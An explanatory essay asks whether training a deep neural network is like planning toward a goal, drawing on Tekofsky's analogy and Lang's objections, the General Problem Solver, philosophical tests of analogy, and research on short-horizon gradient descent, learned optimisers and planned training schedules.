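# Is training a deep network like planning toward a goal?

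## What is being compared with what?

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cat", by passing numbers through a series of layers. A training procedure fits the program's rules to examples, so nobody has to write them by hand. Planning means choosing an action now because a model predicts that the action, or a sequence it begins, will lead to a desired state. Both have a beginning, a middle and an end, and some writers on artificial intelligence see this similarity as a hint about what intelligence is.

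*Loose Threads on Intelligence* (Tekofsky, 2022) compares intelligence, which maps the current state of the world to a target state (or at least a target direction), with deep learning, which maps an input layer to an output layer. Tekofsky describes intelligence as finding a path through possible states of the world, and treats "path finding" as a poetic name for optimisation. In her comparison, a person looks for actions that lead from the present state to a wanted one, and a network learns by setting the right weights in all the hidden layers between its input and output. She immediately added that this might be a "tautological non-insight". When a reader, Leon Lang, raised objections, she replied that she had meant a shared structure, not identical processes, and that the match might not be a good one anyway.

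Her doubt is fair, because the word "mapping" is so broad. A mapping is any function that assigns an output to every input, so a printed price list is one. Whether networks and planners share anything beyond that depends on how each gets from input to output.

### Inside a network

A network's input layer holds the input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. To compute a number in the next layer, the program multiplies each number in the previous layer by a factor called a weight, adds up the results, and applies a simple rule such as replacing a negative sum with zero. The weights are adjustable, and together they determine which mapping the network computes. The program computes each later layer in the same way, and the numbers in the last layer are the output. The middle layers are called "hidden" because the training examples specify only the input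 and the output. For instance, an example might pair a photograph with the word "cat" without specifying the numbers in between. The values that a middle layer computes for a given input are a hidden representation of that input.

The smallest network of this kind has one number in each layer and so two weights. If the weight into the hidden layer is 0.5 and the weight out of it is 3, an input of 2 gives a hidden value of 1 and an output of 3. If the wanted output is 5, the network's output is 2 too low. The loss is a number that measures how far the outputs are from the wanted ones. A common choice is to square the gap, which here gives 4.

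Training lowers the loss by changing the weights. To guide these changes, backpropagation calculates how strongly each weight affects the loss, working from the last layer back to the first. With a gap of 2 and a squared loss, a slight rise in the output lowers the loss at a rate of 4 per unit. The hidden value is multiplied by 3 to give the output, so its rate is 3 × 4 = 12. The first weight is multiplied by the input, 2, to give the hidden value, so its rate is 2 × 12 = 24. The second weight is multiplied by the hidden value, 1, so its rate is 1 × 4 = 4. These multiplications follow the chain rule of calculus. Gradient descent then changes every weight by a small amount in proportion to its rate. If each change is a hundredth of the rate, the weights become 0.74 and 3.04, the output rises to about 4.5 and the loss drops to about 0.25. Large networks have billions of weights, and training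 them takes a great many steps over a great many examples, but each step is of the same kind.

That one step also raised the hidden value from 1 to 1.48, although no one had set a target for it, and changed the network's answers for inputs not used in the step. For example, an input of 1 used to give 1.5 and now gives about 2.25.

All of this describes training. Using a trained network is much simpler. Someone supplies an input, the numbers run forward through the layers, and the weights stay as they are. There is no loss to compute, since nobody has the right answer to compare with the output. A hospital that runs a finished network on a thousand scans applies the same mapping a thousand times. Saying that deep learning maps inputs to outputs blurs this difference, because learning is the search for a mapping and the finished network computes it. One of Lang's objections to Tekofsky starts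 from this difference: people train a network once and then use it repeatedly, whereas someone who searches for a path usually takes it only once.

### A planner at work

The classic planning program is the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon created in 1957 and meant to work on any problem that a user could describe in the right form. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) presented the program. It used means-end analysis, in which it compared the present state with the goal and picked an action that would reduce the difference. If something stood in the way of that action, the program made removing the obstacle a subgoal and applied the same method to it.

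Newell and Simon had a homely illustration, which Spector quotes in *Planning*, a set of lecture slides. A father wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between what he has and what he wants is one of distance, and his car changes distance, but the car won't work without a new battery. A repair shop has batteries. The shop doesn't know that he needs one, so he has to tell it, and for that there is the telephone. A program needs the same knowledge in a stricter form, and a simplified version might look like this:

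| Action | What must hold first | What becomes true | What becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone the shop | The telephone works | The shop knows of the fault | Nothing |
| Have the shop fit a battery | The shop knows of the fault | The car works | Nothing |
| Drive to school | The son is at home; the car works | The son is at school | The son is at home |

The planning procedure in Spector's slides keeps a stack of unfinished goals and actions and always works on the top item. In the example, a son is at home, the telephone works, and the goal is for the son to be at school. The program puts this goal on the stack, looks for an action that would achieve it, and finds driving. It adds driving to the stack, and on top of that the two conditions for driving, that the son is at home and that the car works. The son is at home, so the program removes that condition. The car doesn't work,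 so the program adds installing a battery, and above that the condition that the shop knows about the fault. The shop doesn't know yet, so the program adds telephoning the shop. Because the telephone works, the program can apply this action, which means adding the fact that the shop knows to its own description of the world, before anyone has made a call. It then applies the battery installation and the drive in the same way. The finished plan is to telephone the shop, install the battery, and drive to school, which is the reverse of the order in which the program found these actions.

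The original program chose its actions slightly differently. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed what the program needed before it could begin: a test for whether it had reached the solution, a set of terms for describing states, a set of operators (actions) with the conditions under which they apply, a set of differences between states with tests to detect them, and a table connecting each difference with the operators relevant to removing it. In the procedure on the slides, the column of things that become true serves the same purpose as that table. In both cases, a person has to supply the knowledge, such as the fact that batteries make cars work.

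The father's problem offers only one action for each need, so he has nothing to choose between. Most problems offer many possible actions at every stage, so the planner has to search. In *Human Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell described an earlier program of theirs, the Logic Theorist, which looked for proofs in symbolic logic. A brute-force search for its proofs would have had to examine so many possibilities that their number has hundreds or thousands of digits. The Logic Theorist used rules of thumb to decide where to look, and for the harder proofs it typically searched a tree of about fifty branches.

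The father's problem includes a desired state and a model of what actions do, and both matter for the comparison with networks. Someone specified the desired state, the son at school, before the work began, and the program can test for it. The model, here the table, predicts the state that will follow from a given state and action. Researchers who work on learning systems often call this a world model. A model can be wrong. Simon pointed out that a chess move on the real board, unlike one a player merely considers, is irrevocable and often has consequences the player did not foresee.

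Planning also involves choosing an action because of its predicted result. The program chooses the telephone call because the table lists "the shop knows of the fault" among the call's effects, and if someone deleted that entry, the program would no longer choose the call. An action can have a result without being chosen for it. Simon's example is the architect Frank Lloyd Wright, whose roofs often leaked because of their design, though he can hardly have chosen the design to make them leak.

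The last part is the subgoal. The program makes a working car a subgoal only because it helps with the school run. If the son were already at school, the goal would be met and the program would never work on the battery. A subgoal depends on the goal in this way, while a mere stage on the way to it does not.

An observer who sees only the father's behaviour cannot tell whether these parts are present. A man who rings the garage out of habit whenever the car is dead does the same thing as a man who works out that he should. Simon and Newell made a similar point about their own programs. If a program produces the same answers as a person, its processes are sufficient for the task, but this does not explain how the person does it, just as predicting that a rabbit will appear does not explain the conjuring trick. Good answers alone therefore do not show whether a network reaches them by planning.

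### From correspondence to choice

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) makes a distinction that bears directly on Tekofsky's comparison, between four relations a model can have to its object. Philosophers of mind sometimes define knowledge as patterns of thought that map to external reality. Yudkowsky objects that such a mapping (a "sensory binding") is of no use to an evolving organism by itself. The organism gains more if it can predict what its senses will report next (a "predictive binding"), and more again if its model is good enough for it to choose actions for their results (a "decisive binding"). He argues that intelligence in the full human sense also requires the ability to reason backward from an image of the desired outcome to an image of the actions it needs (a "manipulative binding").

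A network needs only the sensory binding to label photographs, while the father with the flat battery needs the manipulative one. Tekofsky's comparison thus uses the same verb for the bottom and the top of Yudkowsky's scale. This does not refute her, because a network may well do more inside than its task demands, and a conceptual argument from 2002 cannot establish what any particular network computes. But the argument does show that "maps one thing to another" falls well short of describing planning. Yudkowsky would probably have disliked the formula anyway, since he admitted to a bias against the search for a single essence of intelligence and blamed that search for much of the field's earlier failure.

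### Four claims in one comparison

Part of the trouble is that the comparison is really several. When Tekofsky writes that a network is finding the function from inputs to outputs, and that people look for actions that lead to a desired future, she is comparing planning with training. Her line about the input layer and the output layer fits the finished network better. The hidden layers suggest intermediate steps, or perhaps intermediate aims. And if intelligence is a matter of finding actions, the natural counterpart in a network is its output. These readings assign the roles of the father's problem quite differently:

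| Claim | Present state | Action | Desired state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training run is a plan | The weights before training | A change of the weights | Weights that give a low loss |
| The layers are steps of a plan | The input | The computation of one layer | The right output |
| Hidden representations are subgoals | The input | The computation that produces the hidden representation | The right output, with the hidden representation as a means to it |
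| The network's output is an action chosen for its result | The situation that the input describes | The output | A state of the world that the output helps to bring about |

The claim that the training run is a plan is about a process that may take weeks and is normally over before anyone uses the network. Whether it is true doesn't depend on whether the network plans after training. The other claims are about what happens when the trained network runs, so the evidence for them has to come from the network's computation.

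Comparing layers to steps is easy to confuse with comparing hidden representations to subgoals, because both comparisons concern the middle of the network. In the father's problem, telephoning the shop is a step, and the shop knowing about the fault is a subgoal. Steps only have to occur in order and lead somewhere, but a subgoal must be something the system seeks because of what it makes possible later. That is a much stronger claim to make about a hidden representation, which is a list of numbers.

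Of the four claims, only the one about the output concerns events outside the computer. Suppose a network labels a scan "tumour" and a surgeon operates. The label had a result, perhaps a very good one. But the network chose the label for that result only if a prediction of what would happen after the label was produced affected which label it produced.

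## When is such an analogy too loose to carry weight?

Leon Lang found the comparison a bit vague and raised four objections to it in a comment on Tekofsky's post. She answered two of them.

Lang's first objection was that having a target direction differs from having a target state. Someone walking to a church tower in an unfamiliar town can take whichever street points most nearly towards it at each corner, or she can work out the whole route on a map before she sets off. The first method is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that works locally but may lead her to a canal with no bridge. Lang thought this difference changed what the comparison means, while Tekofsky saw only a difference in time horizon. Her reply fits her broad idea of optimisation, which includes heuristics with no guarantee of success and even a tree growing towards the light. Lang answered that a chain of local choices may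 also lead to a desirable outcome, but that the computation behind it is vastly different from one that considers the end result and makes a whole plan to reach it. He wasn't sure that he and Tekofsky really disagreed here. The difference does matter for networks, though, because gradient descent computes only a direction at each step.

He also suggested, as a nitpick, that "transform" would be a better verb than "map". Tekofsky didn't take this up, but the suggestion has some merit. A mapping only pairs things up, and writing "son at home" next to "son at school" doesn't get the boy to school. Transforming one state into the other takes a process, and the planner's whole job is to find that process. "Transform" suits networks less well, since a network that labels a photograph "cat" doesn't change the photograph.

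Lang's third objection was that people reuse a network but usually don't reuse a path. Tekofsky pointed out that she can learn the best route to work and then take it every day. Lang replied that a commuter who retrieves a remembered route is no longer planning. He described planning as finding a good result for the present moment, and learning as finding a solution that can be used repeatedly. He thought planning was useful because the world is too complex for people to get by on what they have memorized. If a bridge on the route is closed, for example, the commuter has to plan again. The distinction between a stored route and a fresh plan will also matter for networks that choose actions, though it is less clear-cut there. A trained network also gives answers for inputs that weren't in its training data, and it can't simply be retrieving those answers.

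Lang's last objection, which Tekofsky also left unanswered, is that a network's output can itself be a path. This is the most serious objection to her scheme as she wrote it. Suppose engineers train a network to take a street map, a starting point and a destination, and to output a list of turns. In Tekofsky's scheme, the output layer corresponds to the target state, and the path lies somewhere between input and output. Here the target state is part of the input, and the path is the output. She could say that the roles vary with the task, but then we could no longer tell from the scheme which part of a network corresponds to the target state.

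### The charge of triviality

Tekofsky's own worry, that she might have written down a tautology, is more serious than any of this. It can be set out as an argument:

1. The comparison likens networks to planners because both take a starting point to an end point.
2. Every computation takes an input to an output.
3. The likeness therefore holds of every computation, including many that involve no planning.
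4. A likeness that planners share with everything else that computes is no reason to think that a particular thing plans.
5. So the comparison gives no reason to think that a network plans, or that training one is a kind of planning.

A thermostat maps a reading of 17 degrees to the output "heater on", and it even has a target state, the 20 degrees on its dial. A sorting program turns the list 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3 and may go through 1, 3, 2 on the way, so pointing to the hidden layers as intermediate steps does not help. Similarly, Lang wrote in his second comment that many Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer) do not optimise anything and "just compute a function".

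The argument is valid, so a defender of the analogy has to reject the first premise and say that the comparison rests on more than a start and an end. Tekofsky offers some support for this, because both sides of her comparison involve search, and a thermostat doesn't search. It switches the heater on below one temperature and off above another, without comparing the results of doing each.

To carry weight, the analogy needs to rest on some structure that planners and networks share and that thermostats and sorting programs lack. That structure might be a set of alternatives and a procedure that compares them by where each would lead, or an intermediate state that occurs because the end result requires it. The same equations might also govern both, as they do when mathematicians treat the layers of a network as a problem in optimal control, the mathematics of steering a changing system toward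 a goal while minimizing a chosen quantity such as time or fuel. Claims like these have the advantage that they could turn out to be false of a given network, whereas no discovery about networks could refute the claim that they turn inputs into outputs.

### Tests from the theory of analogy

Philosophers and psychologists have long tried to say what separates a good analogy from an idle one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) says that an argument from analogy usually starts from known similarities between a familiar thing, the source, and a less familiar one, the target, and infers a further similarity. In 1785, for example, the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets orbit the sun and turn on their axes as the earth does, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think them inhabited.

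In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse laid out arguments like Reid's in two columns, one for each thing. The similarities run across the table. The connections within one thing, such as a cause and its effect, run down a column. John Maynard Keynes had earlier supplied names for the rows. Known similarities are the positive analogy, known differences the negative analogy, and features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target are the neutral analogy. For a planner and a finished network, the table might begin like this:

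| Feature | Planner | Finished network | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something given at the start | The present state | The input | Positive |
| Stages in between | Intermediate states | Hidden representations | Positive |
| A result | A plan | An output | Positive |
| The wanted end is available before the work begins | Yes | Not in general: the wanted outputs belong to training | Negative |
| A step occurs because of its predicted result | Yes | Unknown | Neutral |

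The dispute is about the last row. Counting the rows above, three likenesses against one difference, is a bad way to fill it in. The philosopher Peter Achinstein observed that "has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Both relations hold between a thing and itself, both hold in either direction, and if either links A to B and B to C, it also links A to C. Swans of the same colour are commonly found in groups, but that is no reason to expect congruent line segments to gather in groups, because the shared properties have nothing to do with flocking.

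Hesse therefore required the connections within the source to be causal, and she ruled out an analogy once the target was shown to lack an essential property of the source. Physicists had developed the theory of heat conduction using an analogy to flowing fluid. On her view, they had to give up the analogy when they discovered that heat, unlike fluid, is not conserved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds these conditions sound in spirit but too strict. Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that metal points would attract lightning because lightning shared twelve other properties with the electricity in his laboratory, though he knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction. Mathematical analogies involve no causes at all. Which properties are essential also depends on the conclusion. The missing goal in the fourth row of the table matters greatly if the conclusion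 is that a network plans, but hardly matters if the conclusion is only that it works in stages.

The psychologist Dedre Gentner, in *Analogy* (2025), defines an analogy as a likeness in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements resemble each other. For example, people often reason about electric current by thinking of water in pipes. Wires don't look much like pipes, but the voltage difference along a wire equals the current times a constant, just as the pressure difference along a pipe equals the flow of water times a constant. In Gentner's account, called structure-mapping, each element in one system corresponds to exactly one in the other. This is a problem for the route-finding network, because its output would have to correspond to both the target state and the path. Gentner also holds that people prefer to carry over relations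 that are connected by a further relation, such as a cause, rather than separate ones.

In the case of the father with the flat battery, "there are steps in between" is an isolated feature, while "the shop fits a battery because the car must work before he can drive" connects a step with what it makes possible. If a hidden representation were connected to a later result in that way, much of the planner's structure would carry over to the network. That structure must also be relevant to the conclusion. For example, biologists have found microbes in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so by analogy there might be simple life on Mars. Mars is colder now than it was 3.5 billion years ago, which makes it a closer match to Antarctica. But cold works against life, so the case for life is probably stronger for ancient Mars than for Mars today.

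The philosopher Paul Bartha requires two things of an analogy. First, the source must have a clear connection between the known similarity and the inferred one. Second, there must be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target. For example, of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, which suggests that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. Bartha would test this analogy by writing out the proof for rectangles, listing what it uses, and checking whether anything on the list is known to fail for boxes, rather than by counting the ways boxes resemble rectangles.

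At its loosest, Tekofsky's comparison fails the first demand regardless of what happens inside a network. The known similarity is that training and planning both have a start, some stages and a result. The inferred similarity is that steps in both occur because of their predicted results. A planner has both features, but the first doesn't imply the second, as the sorting program shows. A defender would have to start from a different similarity, based on a feature of the planner that is related to its planning.

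### Three questions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that nobody has ever formulated an acceptable rule for valid inference by analogy, so no test will give a comparison a mark out of ten. But these accounts can be boiled down to questions that one can put to each version of the comparison between networks and planners:

1. Which part corresponds to which?
2. Do the relations between the parts carry over?
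3. Does the likeness predict or build anything new?

The first question comes from Hesse's columns and Gentner's one-to-one correspondence. Its answer has to stay the same throughout the argument, so "the goal" cannot mean the loss in one sentence and the output in the next. The second question combines Gentner's emphasis on relations with Bartha's demand for a connection that matters to the conclusion. A comparison could pass the first and fail the second if every part had a counterpart but no part of the network played the role its counterpart plays in the plan.

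Analogies can also have practical uses. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds structurally similar to morphine, hoping to find a drug against spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which he had seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might share morphine's narcotic effects too, and tests on animals and then people showed that it was an effective painkiller. Engineers have used analogies in design. The equations for an ideal fluid match those for a twisted structure, so engineers can run water through a system of pipes to work out the stresses in a structure before it is built.

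A useful analogy can turn out to be wrong. In the nineteenth century, some physicists thought of atoms as tuning forks and searched the lines in the spectrum of light for the patterns that vibrating forks would produce. Quantum theory later explained atomic spectra in an entirely different way. Because the analogy gave them specific patterns to look for, the physicists could find out that it was misleading. A comparison that fits every computation can't be proved wrong in this way, but it also gives researchers nothing specific to look for.

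Tekofsky's formula does poorly by these standards. Its roles change with the task, it doesn't specify which relations carry over, and she drew no prediction from it. But an analogy can give us a reason to investigate an idea without showing that the idea is probably true. Darwin said only that his analogy between the breeding of farm animals and natural selection helped make his hypothesis probable "in some very slight degree", and he then tested the hypothesis against the facts. Tekofsky claimed about as little for her analogy, and more precise versions of it may do better.

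### What the names bring with them

The comparison may appeal partly because the word "mapping" appears on both sides. People more easily recall a case that resembles the present one on the surface than one that shares only its structure. Gentner describes a 2015 experiment in which participants had to build a persuasive analogy for a scenario that matched the plot of a film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Seventy per cent used the film when the scenario also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30 per cent when the resemblance was mostly structural. So how easily an analogy comes to mind is poor evidence that the two cases share a structure.

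Programmers can also mislead themselves with the names they choose. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, attacked this habit among his colleagues and admitted to it himself. He called such names "wishful mnemonics". Ireson-Paine's later summary, which has the same title, explains that they describe what a programmer would like the program to do rather than what it does. A researcher who calls a program's main loop "understand" has assumed what he set out to show. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead, to see whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding.

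He also distrusted the word "goal," which occurs throughout accounts of planning programs. In the father's problem, the goal on the program's stack deserves the name because a different entry there would make the program look for different actions. If someone calls a hidden representation in a network a subgoal, we can likewise ignore the label and check how the representation affects what the network computes.

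Some writers on machine learning want to go further and replace the term "deep learning" with "function approximation". They complain that words like "training" suggest an animal that may turn on its owner, when the mathematics is closer to fitting a curve to data. If a statistician fits a line to a set of points by minimising the squared distances to them, the line does not contain a representation of those distances or a wish to reduce them. On this view, it is equally odd to expect a network to contain the loss that its training lowered. A program that learns a video game can likewise be described without saying that "a digital brain taught itself to play". An older method keeps a table of the expected score for each action in each situation. In a game where the ball can be anywhere on the screen, the table would need far too many rows, so programmers replace it with a network that estimates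 the scores.

Critics of this renaming reply that "function approximation" has misleading associations too. Most people will picture a smooth curve through dots on graph paper, and large networks differ from that picture in many ways. The phrase also doesn't describe how a network computes its function. Choosing a good chess move, for example, is a function from positions to moves, and a network that approximates it well may have to do something like looking ahead. Replacing "network" with "function approximator" in an argument that trained networks will come to pursue goals makes the argument no stronger or weaker. Ruling out goal-directed behaviour would require a separate reason why function approximators can't produce it, or seldom do. Those who favour the new name expect people to build agents deliberately, with networks as components, but they accept that "function" is too general a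 notion to rule out an agent inside a network.

The critics are right about that, but the charge of triviality also applies to their reply that a network is a mapping. A planner also computes a function, from a situation and a goal to a plan, so calling a network a mapping isn't evidence for or against planning.

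## Does gradient descent plan, or does it only move downhill?

The first of the four claims treats the training run as a plan. The weights are the state, a change to the weights is an action, and weights with a low loss are the goal. Unlike the roles in Tekofsky's formula, these stay the same throughout training. Two parts of the planner also have real counterparts in training.

Gradient descent has two parts of a planner, a goal test and a model of what actions do. The loss serves as the goal test, like the General Problem Solver's comparison between the present state and the goal. Backpropagation provides the model by computing a rate for every weight, and the program can use these rates to predict how a change will affect the loss before making it. The prediction is accurate only for small changes. In the earlier network with two weights, the rates were 24 and 4 and the changes were 0.24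 and 0.04, so the predicted fall in the loss was 24 × 0.24 + 4 × 0.04 = 5.92. But the loss started at only 4, and it fell by about 3.75. With changes a tenth as large, the predicted fall is 0.59 and the actual fall is 0.57.

So a sceptic should concede that gradient descent chooses a change because of its predicted result. But the prediction reaches only one small step ahead. If the father with the flat battery could do only things that brought his son nearer to the school, he would never phone the garage, because the call leaves the boy where he is. The General Problem Solver set up a subgoal at that point, which gradient descent cannot do. If a change would raise the loss now but make a large fall possible later, gradient descent moves the other way.

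Gradient descent computes one direction from the current weights and takes a step in it, without comparing whole courses of action. The father's program tried out actions on its description of the world, whereas gradient descent changes the weights themselves and then computes a new direction from wherever they end up.

### Two steps across a valley

A small example shows the drawback of this. Suppose a network has two weights, x and y, and the loss is ½(x² + 10y²). The loss is zero when both weights are zero and rises much more steeply along y than along x, so its surface is shaped like a long, narrow valley. Training starts at x = 1 and y = 1, where the loss is 5.5. The gradient is (x, 10y), so a step of size s multiplies x by 1 − s and y by 1 − 10s.

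A short-sighted procedure picks the step size that minimizes the next loss. From the starting point, that step size is about 0.1009 and leads to x = 0.899 and y = −0.009. A planner that looks two steps ahead uses step sizes of 0.1 and then 1.

| Procedure | Step sizes | Loss after one step | Loss after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single step, twice | 0.1009, then 0.918 | 0.4046 | About 0.030 |
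| Two-step plan | 0.1, then 1 | 0.4050 | 0 |
| The same plan in reverse order | 1, then 0.1 | 405 | 0 |

The planner accepts a slightly worse loss after the first step because that step makes y exactly zero, so the second step can be as large as x requires without changing y. In the short-sighted run, y is still −0.009, and a step of size 1 would multiply it by −9, so the procedure takes a smaller step. It lands at about x = 0.074 and y = 0.074, back on the diagonal where it began, and continues to zigzag towards zero without ever reaching it. For the planner, y = 0 is a subgoal like the working car, worth reaching because of the step it allows.

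Ordinary gradient descent does even less than the short-sighted procedure, since it uses a preset step size and doesn't compare different sizes.

However, looking only one step ahead does worse than planning in this example only because plain gradient steps have no memory of earlier ones. Many training programs use momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) cites a result by James Martens and Roger Grosse about bowl-shaped losses like this one. If a program picks the step size and momentum that are best for the next step, it reproduces the classical conjugate gradient method, and no other sequence of step sizes and momenta gives a lower loss at any step. In the example, the loss would fall to 0.4046 and then to 0.

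### What noise does to short sight

Real training is noisier than this. To save time, a program usually estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, so each step goes partly in the wrong direction. Wu and colleagues built a bowl-shaped loss with 1,000 dimensions, some steep and some shallow, and added noise to the gradient. They compared three ways of setting the step size and momentum over 250 steps. A fixed setting ended with an expected loss of 42.19. Choosing whichever setting was best for the next step each time ended at 63.86, worse than the fixed setting. A schedule tuned to minimize the final loss ended at 4.25.

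The noise makes the weights jitter across the steep directions, and smaller steps reduce the jitter at once. The short-sighted procedure therefore shrinks its steps early, and they are then too small to make much progress along the shallow directions. The tuned schedule kept the step size large for about 50 steps and then began to shrink it. Wu and colleagues had to cap the step size because the tuned schedule otherwise let the loss grow enormous during training, as in the last row of the table. When they removed the noise, the short-sighted schedule matched the tuned one. They also proved that, for plain steps without momentum, being short-sighted does not worsen the result if every direction is equally steep and equally noisy.

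They found the same bias in a network that learned to recognise handwritten digits. They tuned schedules to give the lowest loss after 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 steps. At 20,000 steps, the schedule tuned for 100 steps had a loss more than a thousand times that of the one tuned for the full run, though the gap in the number of misread digits was less drastic. In another experiment, the program adjusted its settings during training by looking five steps ahead. The step sizes soon became tiny, and the network did worse than one with a hand-tuned fixed step size. When they removed the noise by using a single batch for the whole lookahead, the steps became so large that training was unstable.

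A little lookahead can therefore be worse than none. But the large gains from a long horizon show that whether training looks ahead is more than a question of wording. If gradient descent already took later steps into account, tuning the schedule for the end of the run would have helped far less. In practice, people often make up for this lack of lookahead by choosing a schedule that worked well in earlier runs.

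### Learning how to step

Another way to add lookahead is to train the optimiser, the procedure that changes the weights. *Learning to Optimize* (Li and Malik, 2016) treats an optimiser as a policy, a mapping from situations to actions. The situation is the current weights, plus the gradients and changes in the loss from the last 25 steps. The action is the next change to the weights, and the policy is trained to minimise the total loss over the whole run. Gradient descent is one such policy, with a fixed rule that uses only the latest gradient.

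Li and Malik replaced this fixed rule with a small neural network and trained it on runs of 40 steps. It began by imitating gradient descent with momentum. Because the cost covered the whole run, a step could gain credit for a fall in the loss that came later. They then tested the learned optimiser on new problems of the kind it had trained on:

- In logistic regression, a standard method of sorting data into two classes, it beat gradient descent, momentum and conjugate gradient at almost every step. Another classical method, L-BFGS, reached slightly lower losses in the end.
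- In fitting lines to data with a measure that plays down outliers, momentum was faster at first, and the learned optimiser overtook it after around 30 steps.
- In training tiny networks with two hidden units, it beat every rival by a wide margin.

It also kept working in runs much longer than 40 steps. This is consistent with what Wu and colleagues found, because these problems were small enough for every step to use all the examples, which removed the noise that makes a short horizon so harmful.

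The follow-up, *Learning to Optimize Neural Nets* (2017), uses lookahead only to build the optimiser. The training method keeps two policies. It solves for a whole run of the simpler one by dynamic programming, working back from the last step to the first, and then trains the other, a neural network, to imitate the result. The finished optimiser takes in recent gradients and outputs a step without trying any alternatives, like Tekofsky's commuter, who worked out the best route once and now just drives it.

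### Training to a timetable

The most thorough way to add foresight is to use optimal control to compute the whole schedule before training starts. In *Meta-Learning Strategies through Value Maximization in Neural Networks*, Carrasco-Davis, Masís and Saxe (2023) start with a guess at how a setting such as the step size should vary over time. Their program uses equations to predict the entire training run, adds up the network's performance along the way and subtracts a penalty for intervening. It then calculates how changing the setting at each moment would affect the total, adjusts the schedule and predicts the run again.

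A program that plans a training run has a model of the whole run, evaluates complete courses of action, and can accept a worse result now for a better one later. Gradient descent on the weights does none of this. In one test, researchers looked for starting weights from which a network could quickly learn any of five tasks, each of which was to tell two handwritten digits apart. MAML, a well-known method, can judge starting weights by the loss after a single training step. Judging them by the loss several steps later gave much better results. When the researchers looked far enough ahead, the program accepted a higher loss after the first step to get a lower loss later.

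Carrasco-Davis and colleagues say that the calculation for this kind of planning is intractable in general, so they used simple networks whose average course of learning follows known equations. Mignacco and Mori (2025), in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, instead described a network with a huge number of weights by a few summary numbers, such as how closely its weights line up with the rule that generated the labels, and planned with equations for those numbers. They note that schedules that are best at each step can beat constant ones but don't in general give the best final result.

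One of their problems was how to order the training examples, half of them easy and half made harder by irrelevant inputs. Starting with the hard examples helped the network align with the true rule, while ending with them kept the weights on the irrelevant inputs small. With a constant step size, the best order was easy, then hard, then easy again. A more realistic network trained on cluttered photographs also did better with this order than with easy-then-hard or hard-then-easy. But when the program could also vary the step size, the best order was easy and then hard, with a sharp drop in the step size at the switch.

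*Optimal Protocols for Continual Learning via Statistical Physics and Control Theory* (2024) applies similar methods to a network that has to learn a second task without forgetting the first. The program starts with a trial schedule of which task to train at each moment. It runs the equations for learning forward, then works backward from the end of training with a second set of equations, as the father's planner does. It revises the schedule and repeats these steps until the schedule stops changing.

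Sometimes the planner needs to know surprisingly little about the future. Njaradi, Latham and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning Rate Schedule for Balancing Effort and Performance*, considered a learner that gains from good performance throughout training but pays for learning fast. Under their assumptions, the best step size at time t is

√((P(T) − P(t)) / β)

where P(t) is the present performance, P(T) is the performance at the end of training under the best schedule, and β sets the cost of effort. If β is 10 and the gap between present and final performance is 0.4, the step size should be 0.2. When the gap has shrunk to 0.1, it should be 0.1. The learner doesn't have to predict the whole run, only where it will end up, and it could estimate that from memories of similar tasks. In one simulation, a forecast that was wrong by up to 20 per cent still gave better results than the best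 constant step size. The formula does require that the learner value later rewards as much as earlier ones and that the cost grow with the square of the step size.

All this work shows that someone can plan a training run, but not that training is itself planning. The plan covers settings such as the step size and the order of examples. Gradient descent follows these settings but doesn't choose them, and it still computes each change to the weights from the current state of training.

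### A wider meaning of planning

The best case for calling training planning comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. In *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a chapter of their textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto define planning as any computation that uses a model to produce or improve a policy. They distinguish searching through states of the world from searching through plans, where each step turns one plan into another, and they count evolutionary methods as searches through plans.

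Much of training fits this definition well. If a network controls a robot, its weights determine what the robot does in every situation, so each setting of the weights is a complete policy. A gradient step changes that policy slightly and usually improves it. If the robot practises in a simulator, the simulator is the model, so gradient descent there is planning in the textbook's sense.

Sutton and Barto have good reasons for defining planning so broadly. In one of their examples, a program explores a maze of 47 squares and is rewarded only at the exit. After each real step, it records what happened, then picks remembered steps at random and learns from them again. Without these extra updates, the program needed about 25 trips to find a nearly perfect route. With five extra updates per real step it needed about five trips, and with fifty it needed three. In plain learning, each trip extends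 the known route back from the exit by only one square. The extra updates extend it much further while the program is still wandering near the start. The program uses the same procedure to learn from real steps and to plan from remembered ones.

van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, go a step further. They call it planning whenever an algorithm uses extra computation, but no new data, to improve its predictions or behaviour, and they reserve "learning" for updates that depend on new experience. On this definition, a program can plan by replaying stored experience. Asked only about situations it has stored, such a memory gives the same answers as a perfect model. They therefore expected replay to do at least as well as a learned model that merely invents next steps from stored situations.

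To test this, they adjusted a replay program, Rainbow DQN, to learn from little data and compared it with published results for SimPLe, which learns a model, on 26 Atari video games. After 100,000 interactions with each game, Rainbow DQN's median score was roughly 25 per cent higher than SimPLe's, and it did better in 17 of the games. It had replayed 3.2 million stored steps, while SimPLe had used 15.2 million generated by its model. So the wide definition passes the third of the earlier tests for an analogy, because it led to a prediction that could have failed.

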